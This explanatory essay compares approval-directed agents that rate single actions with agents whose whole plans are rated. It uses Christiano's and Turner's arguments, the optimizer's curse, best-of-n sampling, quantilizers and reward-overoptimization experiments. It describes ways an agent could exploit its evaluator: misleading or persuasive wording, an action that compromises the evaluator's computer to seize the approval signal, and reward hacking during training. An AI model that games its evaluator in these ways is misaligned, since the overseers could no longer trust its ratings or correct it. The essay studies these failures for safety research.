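# Whether rating single actions instead of whole plans limits exploitation of the evaluator

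## Approval-directed agents and the case for rating single actions

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system that estimates how highly a particular person would rate each action it could take, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested the design in December 2014 as an alternative to systems that pursue their own goals. It is one case of a common arrangement in which an *evaluator* scores what an agent proposes. The evaluator may be a person, another AI system, or a *reward model*, which developers train to predict human ratings and use in place of human raters.

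An agent that always takes the highest-rated option selects both for options that are good and for options that the evaluator overrates. If the agent is capable and has only the score to go by, it has reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes. An *adversarial input* is an option that gets a high rating by exploiting such a mistake. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for getting a high score through behaviour that the designers would not want. Christiano argued that the danger is smaller when the evaluator rates one action at a time instead of whole outcomes. In 2022, the researcher Alex Turner accepted a version of this claim for small sets of actions but rejected it for actions as rich as a few paragraphs of English.

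For example, an AI assistant might work for a manager whose contract with a delivery firm is about to expire. In one version, the assistant presses one of ten buttons, such as "renew the contract", "ask for a discount" or "invite bids from other firms". In the other, it writes the manager a 200-word recommendation. Either way, the manager rates what the assistant submits. An *action* is whatever the agent submits for one rating, so a button press is an action and so is the entire recommendation. The *action space* is the set of all actions the agent could submit at one step, which is the ten button presses in the first version and every possible 200-word text in the second. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses together and the evaluator rates together, such as a month of button presses submitted as one package.

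### Hugh and Arthur

In the 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, Christiano calls the evaluator Hugh and the agent Arthur. (The website Arbital carries a copy of the essay, which comes from his blog on AI control.) Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, Arthur picks the action a in the action space A that maximizes E[r(a)], where r(a) is the rating Hugh would give a and the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about that rating. Given a system that could assign probabilities to ordinary sentences, the program would be short. For each action, it would use the system to estimate how Hugh would rate that action from 0 to 1 after a few hours' thought.

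Much of this scheme's appeal is that Hugh does very little actual rating, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once. Because the long deliberation is hypothetical, Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude with more time, computing power and assistants than Hugh could actually devote to the decision. Hugh can also rate at a very fine grain. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh might rate each choice about which line of play to explore, and the resulting system could play far better than Hugh does. The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits each decision. If Hugh rates only the final moves, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are strong, and Hugh may be wrong.

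This scheme still takes consequences into account, because Christiano instructs Hugh to give a higher rating to whichever action he expects to turn out better. The rating scale affects how much risk Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, because it is the best action with probability 0.99. Arthur therefore drives across at a 1% risk of disaster. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing an unsound one, and 0.995 for waiting, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting has 0.995, so Arthur waits. Christiano recommends graded ratings like these, and also recommends that Hugh mark down any action that was reckless given what Arthur knew.

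So the evaluator looks ahead in both designs, but an evaluator of outcomes has to judge whole futures. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the first essay, Christiano argues that a future may span billions of years and contain worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers, and that nobody could assess it without first learning more than humanity yet knows. Rating an action requires less knowledge. Christiano gives the example of a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Someone who rates the outcome has to find out where the diamond is. Someone who rates the choice only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, so Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows.

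Errors also do more harm when the evaluator rates outcomes. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a search through all possible future worlds for one that meets a set of criteria. Some terrible worlds meet them all. An unconstrained search will eventually find one, and the people who inspect it will find it irresistible, even if no malicious designer put it there. The thought experiment was inspired by an earlier proposal of Christiano's own, which would have defined good outcomes by what a person would conclude after an extraordinarily long period of reflection.

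Christiano thinks approval-directed systems should fail more gently than systems that pursue goals. If the user is apathetic and rates carelessly, an approval-directed agent does slack work, which the user can notice and correct, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the fault. In a later Arbital post, where he calls approval-directed systems act-based agents, Christiano pictures the right behaviour as a point inside a huge crater of good-enough behaviours. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, and later corrections can take it the rest of the way. Even a very crude model of human beings is enough to predict that users will not approve of an action that kills them. However, an approval-directed system has only as much foresight as its user.

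Ryan Carey, in a reply to that post, agreed that the crater exists for the kinds of actions people ordinarily take. An agent that draws its actions from roughly normal human behaviour will probably stay near the good-enough ones. But Carey argued that an agent that optimizes can end up at an extreme nobody foresaw, because it searches for the best-scoring action, so rating actions would then have the same problem as rating outcomes.

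### The defence of maximization

Christiano addresses that worry in Arbital's *In defense of maximization*. Its set-up is closer to something an engineer could build. A system proposes a stream of actions and carries out most of them without human involvement, while a human operator reviews a small fraction beforehand. The system chooses every action to maximize the approval the operator would give it if they reviewed it. Approval is a proxy for good consequences, which are what people care about, and Christiano grants that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes, which a maximizer is designed to reach.

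He describes three ways this can go wrong. The agent may shape an action so that the evaluator misunderstands it and credits it with impossibly good results. For example, the office assistant might word its recommendation so that the manager mistakes a one-off rebate for a yearly saving. The agent may also exploit human fallibility, so that the top-rated recommendation is the most persuasive one, whatever the merits of the delivery firm. In the most extreme case, just viewing the action compromises the evaluator's computer and lets the agent seize the approval signal.

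Each of these failures requires an action whose content the agent can shape. A manager may well overrate one of the ten buttons, perhaps because "renew" is the comfortable choice, and the assistant will then press it too often. But the assistant did not write the labels and cannot reword them, so the damage is limited to the worst that one of ten known buttons can do.

Christiano's main reply is that the evaluator approves actions, not consequences, which he says greatly limits the scope for trouble. An agent that maximizes a score over outcomes can rearrange anything in the world so long as the result satisfies the letter of the criteria, a failure known as perverse instantiation. When the evaluator approves actions, the error has to occur while the evaluator is considering the action. He writes that this still leaves problems such as deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the evaluator,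 which he considers much less troubling and apparently much easier to address. He offers no calculation to support that judgment. His reply also doesn't rule out the three failures he describes, since all of them happen while the evaluator is considering an action. The argument strongly supports the claim that rating actions is safer than rating outcomes, but gives weaker support to the claim that rating actions is safe.

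He relies on help for the evaluator to address the remaining failures. Other AI systems of comparable power can point out possible misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections to a proposal, or the evaluator can moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals. For instance, the manager could have a second assistant criticize the first one's recommendation before rating it. Slightly weaker systems can search in advance for vulnerabilities that nobody could fix on the spot, such as an action that would irreversibly damage the rating process as soon as someone looked at it.

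In his last reply, Christiano argues that if Hugh's approval governs Arthur's internal steps of reasoning as well as his final actions, Hugh can refuse to approve steps that search for ways to fool him, even where those steps would raise the final rating. No part of Arthur would then search for Hugh's errors. The regress into internal steps has to end somewhere, and Christiano hopes it ends in routines weaker than Hugh, for which the problem is smaller and more familiar. He regards whether anyone can organize a capable AI system this way as the biggest open question about the approach.

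In the Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction, he concedes that if people train such a system on their own ratings, its actions "will be optimized so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". The one mitigation he mentions is that the incentive operates only when a human sees the action, not when the system carries it out. He notes that some researchers consider the distortion a deal-breaker. In the defence of maximization, he says he has no credible concrete scenario in which it goes badly, but would still be more comfortable with systems that do not apply their ingenuity to exploiting their users.

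### Turner's exception for text

Turner's criticism starts from that discomfort. In 2022 Turner gave the name *grader optimization* to a design in which the agent's main or only aim is a high output from its evaluator, or "grader". The evaluator can be hypothetical, as when an agent seeks the plan that Albert Einstein would rate highest after thinking about it for a while, so the agent doesn't have to tamper with anything physical. Rewarding a system during training does not by itself make it a grader optimizer, because the reward changes the system without necessarily becoming its aim. Similarly, a person whose only aim is to find the plan they themselves would rate as most fun is a grader optimizer, but a person who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not.

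Turner illustrates the problem with a parable about a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. In one version, the child comes to care about working hard and behaving well, and in the other, he comes to care about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. As long as the mother is cleverer than the child, she cannot tell the versions apart. Then the child who cares about evaluations begins to notice quirks in them. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve time near the gym teacher, and the child works a little less and spends a little more time around the gym. A vastly more intelligent child might discover that a strange series of scribbles on a blackboard, together with a tilt of the head, makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The child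 who cares about working hard and behaving well has no reason to look for such scribbles, because a high rating is not his goal.

Arthur's rule closely fits Turner's definition, at least when Arthur's own reasoning is not also approval-directed, and Turner lists approval-directed agents among the designs that researchers should give up. However, an approval-directed agent searches over actions rather than plans, and the action space is exponentially smaller because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. When the action space is small, Turner expects the problem of adversarial inputs to be fairly tame, though Turner has separate objections to the design. But if the action space is rich enough to include three-paragraph descriptions in English, Turner expects it to contain seriously adversarial actions that smart approval-directed agents will find and exploit.

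Christiano contrasts actions with consequences, and Turner contrasts them with plans. The difference hardly matters for buttons, because a button press is neither a consequence nor a plan. But a 200-word recommendation can contain a plan, such as letting the contract lapse in April, running a trial with two smaller firms, and signing with the cheaper one in June. The manager who rates that text as a single action has in effect rated a plan. Rating "one action at a time" determines how often the evaluator gives a rating but not how much each rating has to cover, and Christiano's definition leaves the size of an action open.

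Part of the dispute is therefore about how many options the agent has, since a larger set is more likely to include one that the evaluator gets badly wrong. The rest is about what the agent gains from exploiting such an option, and whether anything in its design drives it to look for one. An assistant that writes a recommendation to get a high rating can gain a lot from the millions of manipulative texts available to it, while one that writes a single recommendation as it normally would gains nothing from them. This second factor is usually called *selection pressure*, meaning how far choosing by rating moves the agent's output away from what it would have produced without selection. Christiano hopes that making agents approval-directed on the inside will keep this pressure off the evaluator's weak points. Turner thinks it unwise to build an agent that applies the pressure at all, and has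 disagreed with another researcher, Rohin Shah, over how robust an evaluator must be to withstand it.

Buttons are the easy case on either account, but the written recommendation is harder to classify. It is a single action submitted for a single rating, as Christiano recommends. It can also contain a misleading figure, a sales pitch or, as a reader suggested to Christiano in 2014, an argument that hacks whoever reads it. It is unclear how much rating one action at a time still protects the manager when the action is a piece of text.

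## How the number of options affects the evaluator's errors

How much a smaller set of options protects the evaluator depends on how small the set is and on the kinds of mistakes the evaluator makes. A simple calculation gives very different estimates of the effect for choosing a button and for writing a 200-word recommendation.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the manager rates ten buttons, and the manager's errors on any given button average out to zero. The assistant presses the button with the highest rating. That button got the highest rating partly because it is good and partly because the manager happened to overrate it, so on average its rating exceeds its true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and a company picks the one with the highest estimate. The company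 should expect that project to be worth less than its estimate, even though nobody is trying to fool anyone.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if an evaluator's ratings are correct on average for any option fixed in advance, it does not, on average, underrate the option it rates highest. Call the top-rated option A and the truly best option B. A's rating is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's rating minus its true value is at least B's rating minus B's true value. B's difference averages zero because B is fixed in advance, so A's difference cannot average less than zero.

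An evaluator overrates its highest-rated option by more when there are more options, but the increase is slow. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all the options are equally good and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed. On average, the evaluator overrates the highest-rated of three options by 0.85 standard deviations, the highest-rated of four by 1.03 and the highest-rated of ten by 1.54.

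The optimizer's curse is strongest when the options are equally good. If they differ in quality, the best one tends to be chosen because it is better, and the curse weakens, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their paper gave an overrating of 0.22 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.05 when the gap is two. Their *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) attributed those figures to a faulty simulation and raised them to 0.54 and 0.21.

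The curse also appears when AI systems choose among their own proposals. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. A program scored each version on a set of test questions and, in the simplest arrangement, kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These gaps built up over many choices because the program reused the same questions in every round, but they still show that selection inflates scores less when the evaluator's errors are smaller.

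### Ten buttons or 10^20 plans

An agent that chooses among k actions at each of T steps has k^T possible plans. If an assistant presses one of ten buttons on each of the 20 working days in a month, it has 10^20 possible plans for the month. A manager who rates one press at a time compares ten options a day, or 200 over the month, while a manager who rates whole plans and approves the best is in effect choosing from all 10^20.

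The figures below are illustrative calculations, not measurements of a real evaluator. The calculations assume that all options are equally good, so any difference in ratings is due to error, and that errors on different options are independent.

| How the evaluator errs | Among 10 actions | Among 10^20 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors: average overrating of the top option, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 9.3 |
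| Heavy-tailed errors: average error on the top option, in multiples of the smallest possible error | 5.7 | 2 × 10^10 |
| One option in a billion fools the evaluator: chance that the set contains one | 1 in 10^8 | near certainty |

With normal errors, adding options raises the overrating only slowly, because large errors are so rare that the search needs vastly more options to find a slightly larger one. For very large sets, the average overrating is close to the square root of 2 ln n standard deviations, where n is the number of options. (Hu and Tang point out that this shortcut fails for small sets, giving 1.67 for four options instead of 1.03.) Because ln(k^T) equals T ln k, the overrating grows with the square root of the plan's length, so doubling the length raises it by only about 40%. The increase is still enough to matter. If the manager's rating errors have a standard deviation of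 5 points out of 100, the manager overrates the highest-rated of ten buttons by about 8 points and the highest-rated of the 10^20 plans by about 47.

The second row uses a Pareto distribution with index 2, in which the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². One error in a hundred is larger than 10, and one in ten thousand is larger than 100. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed because extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. The largest error grows with the square root of the number of options, so a hundred times as many options means an error ten times as large. Under normal errors, a hundredfold increase from 10^20 to 10^22 options would add only about half a standard deviation to the largest error.

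In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a rating as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and examine the outputs whose ratings pass a rising threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true quality, the outputs that pass end up no better on average than unselected outputs, because a very high rating nearly always comes from a very large error. If the tails of the errors are light enough, as in a bell curve, and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the outputs that pass keeps rising. So considering more plans gives a manager with bell-curve errors better plans along with more inflated ratings, but may give a manager with heavy-tailed errors only the inflated ratings.

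To see which kind of evaluator is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues had two reward models score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) and some written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one set of scores on random text was ambiguous. This is moderately reassuring about those two models. However, a sample of 30,000 texts can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a billion, and the scores are only indirect evidence about errors. Kwa and colleagues' more hopeful results also assume that errors are independent of quality, which they say is probably not true in practice.

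An evaluator can also cap its ratings. Christiano's Hugh rates on a scale from 0 to 1, so no option can get a rating of 2 × 10^10. A cap does not prevent the error in the third row of the table, where a worthless option gets the top rating.

Rating single actions helps most in that third case. If one option in a billion fools the evaluator, the chance that a set of ten buttons includes one is 1 in 10^8, and the chance that any of the month's 200 options does is 1 in 5 million. The 10^20 plans would contain about a hundred billion such options. The risk also rises abruptly with plan length. With ten buttons a day, the chance that at least one plan fools the manager is about 10% for eight-day plans, 63% for nine-day plans and more than 99.99% for ten-day plans.

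The siren-worlds thought experiment, about searching all possible futures for one that passes inspection, comes with a similar suggestion to search only the futures that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. There would be about 33 million of them, probably too few to include one that is superb at looking good. If one future in a billion were like that, the chance of including one would be about 3%. The suggestion requires that none of the decisions involve switching on an AI that itself tries to pass the inspection, because having few options offers little protection if one of them was designed to fool the evaluator.

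### When the errors go together

The table assumes that the evaluator's errors on the 10^20 plans are independent, but real evaluators make related mistakes about related options. Smith and Winkler illustrate the difference with two equally good options, each of which the evaluator is equally likely to rate too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one rating is too high, so the chosen option is usually overrated. If the errors always match, both ratings are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's rating is right on average. Negatively related errors make the curse worse than independent errors do.

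An error that affects every option equally cannot change which one comes top, so only the part that differs between options contributes to the curse. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the variance in the errors was common to all the competing versions, mainly because each version was scored by comparison with the same current instructions. If errors are normal and half their variance is common, the overrating falls by about 30%, to 1.1 standard deviations among ten options and 6.6 among 10^20, so it is still about six times as large in the larger set.

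Other patterns can eliminate the difference. Suppose the manager judges a month by rating each day's press and adding up the ratings. There are still 10^20 plans, but the manager makes only 200 separate errors, one for each button on each day. The best-rated month consists of the best-rated button on each day, and these are the same buttons the assistant would have pressed if the manager had rated the days one by one. If the errors are normally distributed, the manager overrates the month with either method by 20 × 1.54, or about 31 times the standard deviation of a single button's error.

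The benefit of rating single actions therefore comes from avoiding mistakes about combinations. A manager might judge each action correctly and still misjudge a sequence, for instance by not noticing that ending one contract on Tuesday and starting the next on Friday leaves the office without deliveries for two days. There are at most k^T different mistakes of this kind, and an evaluator who judges a plan mostly by adding up its parts makes far fewer.

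Related errors can also cause problems on a small menu. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Under what he calls *Goodhart's Curse*, optimizing a proxy tends to select options that the proxy overrates, even if it is accurate on average among nearby options. If the proxy overrates a large group of options, a search can select one of them even from a small set. A manager who overrates anything that avoids a meeting will probably find at least one such button among the ten. Small sets protect well against rare, isolated mistakes but poorly against common ones, though people are also most likely to notice common mistakes.

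### How many messages there are

In the button example, rating one action at a time reduces the number of options from 10^20 to 10, which makes an enormous difference in the worst cases. To apply the same reasoning to a written recommendation, we need to know how many recommendations are possible. Such counts are usually given in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities.

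Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated how many bits a character of English carries by testing how well a person could guess the next one. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.76 bits. But English is so predictable that a subject who knew the preceding 100 characters guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times in 100. From the number of guesses the subject needed, Shannon calculated that a character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits in such a context.

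Later measurements mostly agree. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a language model's predictions on 925 short stories and got a result consistent with one bit. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that four models gave estimates within Shannon's range at 100 characters of context. The estimates kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so one bit may be too high for long documents. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists higher estimates from some older methods, up to 1.77 bits.

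At one bit per character, a message of 1,200 characters, or about 200 words, carries about 1,200 bits, so there are about 2^1200, or 10^361, possible messages. Each choice among ten buttons carries 3.3 bits, so the assistant's 20-day plan carries about 66. Choosing one message therefore involves as many options as choosing a plan of about 360 steps with ten options each. A sentence of 66 characters has about as many possible versions as the 20-day plan.

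The exact entropy of English hardly affects this comparison. At 0.6 bits per character, there are about as many plausible messages as sequences of 217 ten-way steps, and at 1.77 bits, about as many as sequences of 640. These counts include only text that an English speaker might write. An agent that can submit any string of letters and spaces has about 10^1718 to choose from, including gibberish that might get a high score from a reward model.

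Most of these messages differ only trivially, and the manager would rate different wordings of the same recommendation much the same. As with plans, the number of separate mistakes is therefore much smaller than the number of options. But even if nine-tenths of the information in a message is wording, the remaining 120 bits are equivalent to 36 ten-way steps, considerably more than in the 20-day plan. A persuasive phrase or a misleading unit can also change the rating without changing the proposal.

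With 10^361 options, the three cases give numbers that are hard to take literally. Independent normal errors would lead the manager to overrate the best message by about 41 standard deviations, and the Pareto errors would reach about 7 × 10^180. Nobody can check whether an evaluator's errors follow any particular curve that far out. The fooling case is more informative because it doesn't assume a shape for the errors. If one message in a billion fooled the manager, about 10^352 messages would do so. Even if only one in 10^300 did, there would still be about 10^61.

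Rating one message at a time still reduces the number of options. An assistant that sends a 1,200-character message on each of 20 days has about 10^7224 possible months of messages, so rating them one by one removes almost all of the combinations, just as it does for buttons. Under independent normal errors, the overrating per decision falls from about 182 standard deviations to 41. But in the fooling case, rating single messages helps hardly at all, because the set of single messages is already far larger than it needs to be to contain an exploit. Christiano's comparison between actions and longer plans is right in both settings, but with text it no longer settles whether the evaluator is safe. Turner's exception for text rests on this arithmetic.

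"One action" might mean one of ten labels that the manager wrote, or one of 10^361 texts that the manager has never seen. To find out how much protection rating single actions gives, a designer has to count the options for each action and work out how many separate ways the evaluator can misjudge them.

Even then, a count shows only which exploits may exist, not whether an agent will find them. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for short texts that one of their reward models would score unusually high. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, but the chat model would write that text only about once in 10^582 attempts.

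## How hard the agent searches among its options

An agent can exploit an evaluator's mistake only if its search reaches that mistake, so the size of the action space alone is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose one in a billion of the 10^361 possible messages fools the manager into giving a top rating. An assistant that drafts ten messages at random and sends the best-rated one has a 1 in 100 million chance of sending a message that fools the manager. Another assistant has only a million stock letters to choose from, one of which fools the manager. If this assistant gets a rating for every letter and sends the best-rated one, it always sends the letter that fools the manager.

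### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way for a language model to search is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes n replies to the same prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and the system sends the reply with the highest score.

Researchers usually measure how far selection shifts a model's output with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each reply, they take the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection makes it more likely, then average over the replies the system sends. The result is in nats. If the system always sends one particular reply that the model would have written one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

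For best-of-n sampling, the calculation is short. Rank all replies by score and give each a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n drafts lands below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so selection multiplies the likelihood of a reply at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor is

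ln n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats for ten drafts and 4.3 for 200. Beyond the first few drafts, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same reply twice, as with long messages, but too high when there are few options. A model that answers yes or no with equal probability can't move by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers it samples. For an assistant that would otherwise press any of ten buttons with equal probability, the limit is ln 10, or 2.3 nats per press.

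### Spending the same ratings on steps or on plans

Suppose the assistant sends the manager one message a day for 20 working days, and the manager has time for 200 ratings. The assistant can draft ten messages each day and send the one the manager rates highest, or draft 200 complete months of messages at the start and use the highest-rated month. The figures below assume that the manager's rating errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the options are equally good.

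| | Best of 10 messages, every day | Best of 200 whole months |
|---|---|---|
| Selection over the month | 28 nats | 4.3 nats |
| Selection in one choice | 1.4 nats | 4.3 nats |
| Average overrating of the chosen item, in standard deviations of one rating | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Most that selection can multiply the chance of any particular month | 10^20 | 200 |

The divergences of successive choices add up, so 20 daily choices of 1.4 nats make 28 nats. To reach the same divergence by choosing among drafts of whole months, the assistant would need about four trillion drafts. Rating single actions can therefore produce much more total selection for the same number of ratings. This improves the month faster if the manager's ratings are good, but if the manager slightly overrates cheerful messages, the assistant can exploit that error 20 times.

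The daily choices serve 20 separate ratings, though. A message on Tuesday that sets up a misleading claim on Friday gains nothing from Friday's rating, so the 28 nats of selection do not all favor one misleading plan for the month. A single mistake also does less damage with daily ratings. If one rated item in a thousand fools the manager, the chance of meeting at least one among 200 is 18% under either method, but the mistake commits the manager to one bad message with daily ratings and a bad month with monthly ratings.

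### Quantilizers

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design, the *quantilizer*, that deliberately limits the search. It starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the messages that careful office workers send. It ranks these actions by rating and picks at random from the top fraction q. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a formal definition that also covers ties at the cut-off.

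With q at 0.1, the quantilizer discards nine-tenths of the distribution and makes everything in the remaining tenth ten times as likely, so expected harm rises by at most a factor of ten, or 1/q in general. If careful office workers send a ruinous message once in a million times, the quantilizer sends one no more than once in 100,000 times. This holds even if the evaluator gives every ruinous message a perfect score.

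Beirami and colleagues derive the same factor for a system that keeps drafting until a reply passes a set score. If a fraction w of the model's replies pass, each of those becomes 1/w times as likely, and the system needs 1/w drafts on average. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The system can send a message only if the model drafts it, so with n drafts no message becomes more than n times as likely.

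Over T steps, a harm can become at most (1/q)^T times as likely. With q at 0.1, that limit is 10^20 for a harm that depends on all 20 days' messages together, which guarantees nothing. For a harm that depends on three messages, the limit is 1,000. If a single message can do the harm, and the office workers' daily risk is the same whatever has happened before, each day's risk rises at most tenfold and so does the month's. The guarantee is strongest for harms that one action can cause, as long as that action is rare in the trusted distribution.

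Turner objects that somebody has to choose the distribution and the fraction. If the starting distribution makes all possible plans equally likely, there may be no fraction for which most of the surviving plans are good. For written messages, a language model trained on human writing is a natural starting point, but that writing includes sales pitches and scams.

### Search that happens during training

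The number of drafts shows how hard best-of-n sampling or a quantilizer searches, but the amount of search is harder to see when a model is trained on ratings. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a model to produce replies that score higher under a reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Ideally, this training makes each reply's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

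That is close to what best-of-n sampling produces. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied a version that draws a random number of drafts and keeps the best. When scores are evenly spread, its output is within 0.007 nats of the ideal trained model's. Developers can also train a model on best-of-n selections, as Meta did with Llama 2, so that it writes on its first attempt the kind of reply that previously needed many. A manager who receives one recommendation from such a model sees no search, although the model's habits may reflect a great deal of selection.

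Training can also raise the chance of a rare message far more than sampling can for the same KL divergence from the original model. Drafting 15 messages and sending the best gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats, and it raises the chance of a one-in-a-billion message that fools the evaluator to at most 15 in a billion. A trained model can send that message one time in ten with a divergence of less than 1.8 nats. The divergence is an average over all replies, so a huge increase in the chance of one rare reply can have little effect on it.

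Training can also work gradually towards a message that fools the evaluator, rather than finding it by luck. It reinforces replies that score a little better than usual, draws new replies from the changed model, and reinforces the best of those. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this optimization amplification in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They say strong training pushes a model towards replies that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where its scores are least reliable.

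A penalty on KL divergence does not reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues mainly studied this penalty and concluded that it fails when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. The Pareto errors from the earlier calculation show why. Among a trillion replies, the largest error is around a million. A model that sends such a reply once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 1,000 points but adds only 0.02 nats of KL divergence. The higher score outweighs the penalty unless β is enormous.

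*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR AI, argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a weaker model that helps supervise it if that model's output is its training signal. It argues that the risk is lower for a tool that only inspects the system's internals and whose verdict never enters the training. The essay adds that the risk also grows with the system's ability, including the computing power available for developing an exploit.

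### Scores that rise while quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard experiment on this question in 2022. Measuring true quality is expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in its place and trained proxy reward models on labels it generated. As they selected harder for a proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, average true quality changes direction at most once. It may keep improving, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Quality therefore doesn't always decline, but once it has peaked and started to fall, more drafts will only make it worse.

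In one test, a small language model wrote 60,000 replies to a single prompt. The proxy score matched true quality except among the top-scoring replies, where a higher score meant a worse reply. When this group was the top 5%, a randomly chosen reply had a 5% chance of being in it. The highest-scoring of ten replies has a 40% chance, and the highest-scoring of 50 has a 92% chance, so an error that rarely affects a single reply affects nearly every choice among 50. From about 50 replies on, a rule that favoured high scores without always taking the highest got about 10% more true quality. Tuning that rule requires some true ratings, which a designer who has only the evaluator lacks.

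They also ran a more realistic version with proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some proxies showed the rise and fall. When a proxy was always at odds with the gold model, it was best not to select at all.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured quality by whether the answer was correct, so they didn't need a gold model. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a small reward model chose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. By the formula above, choosing from 512 answers is a shift of at most 5.2 nats, which is less than the assistant accumulates in four days of picking the best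 of ten messages.

Each answer in that experiment was one action that received one rating, so rating single actions did not prevent the collapse. The models were small, and a better reward model might postpone the decline, though it occurred with all three reward models that Yu and colleagues tried on GSM8K. The language model produced independent attempts at the right answer, not attempts to fool the reward model, and choosing among them was enough to cause the decline.

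One remedy keeps the choice closer to ordinary replies. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers, so its error is larger on unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. Ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer did even better on BIG-Bench Hard, at 22.1%, so using the reward model's score there made the choice worse.

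### How robust the evaluator has to be

The argument between Turner and Rohin Shah is about agents that search much harder than this. In 2022 Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter. The common reply is that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, but Turner answers that this stops being true when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to exploit it. Turner also thinks such a system wastes effort, because one part of it attacks the evaluator while another defends it.

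Shah replied that the evaluator only needs to be robust enough that the agent in question can't exploit its errors, not robust against every possible input. An evaluator that one message in a billion can fool is good enough for an assistant that writes ten ordinary drafts, but not for a model that has trained for a long time on that evaluator's scores. Much of the disagreement is then about how far an evaluator's robustness can keep up with the agent's ability to exploit it.

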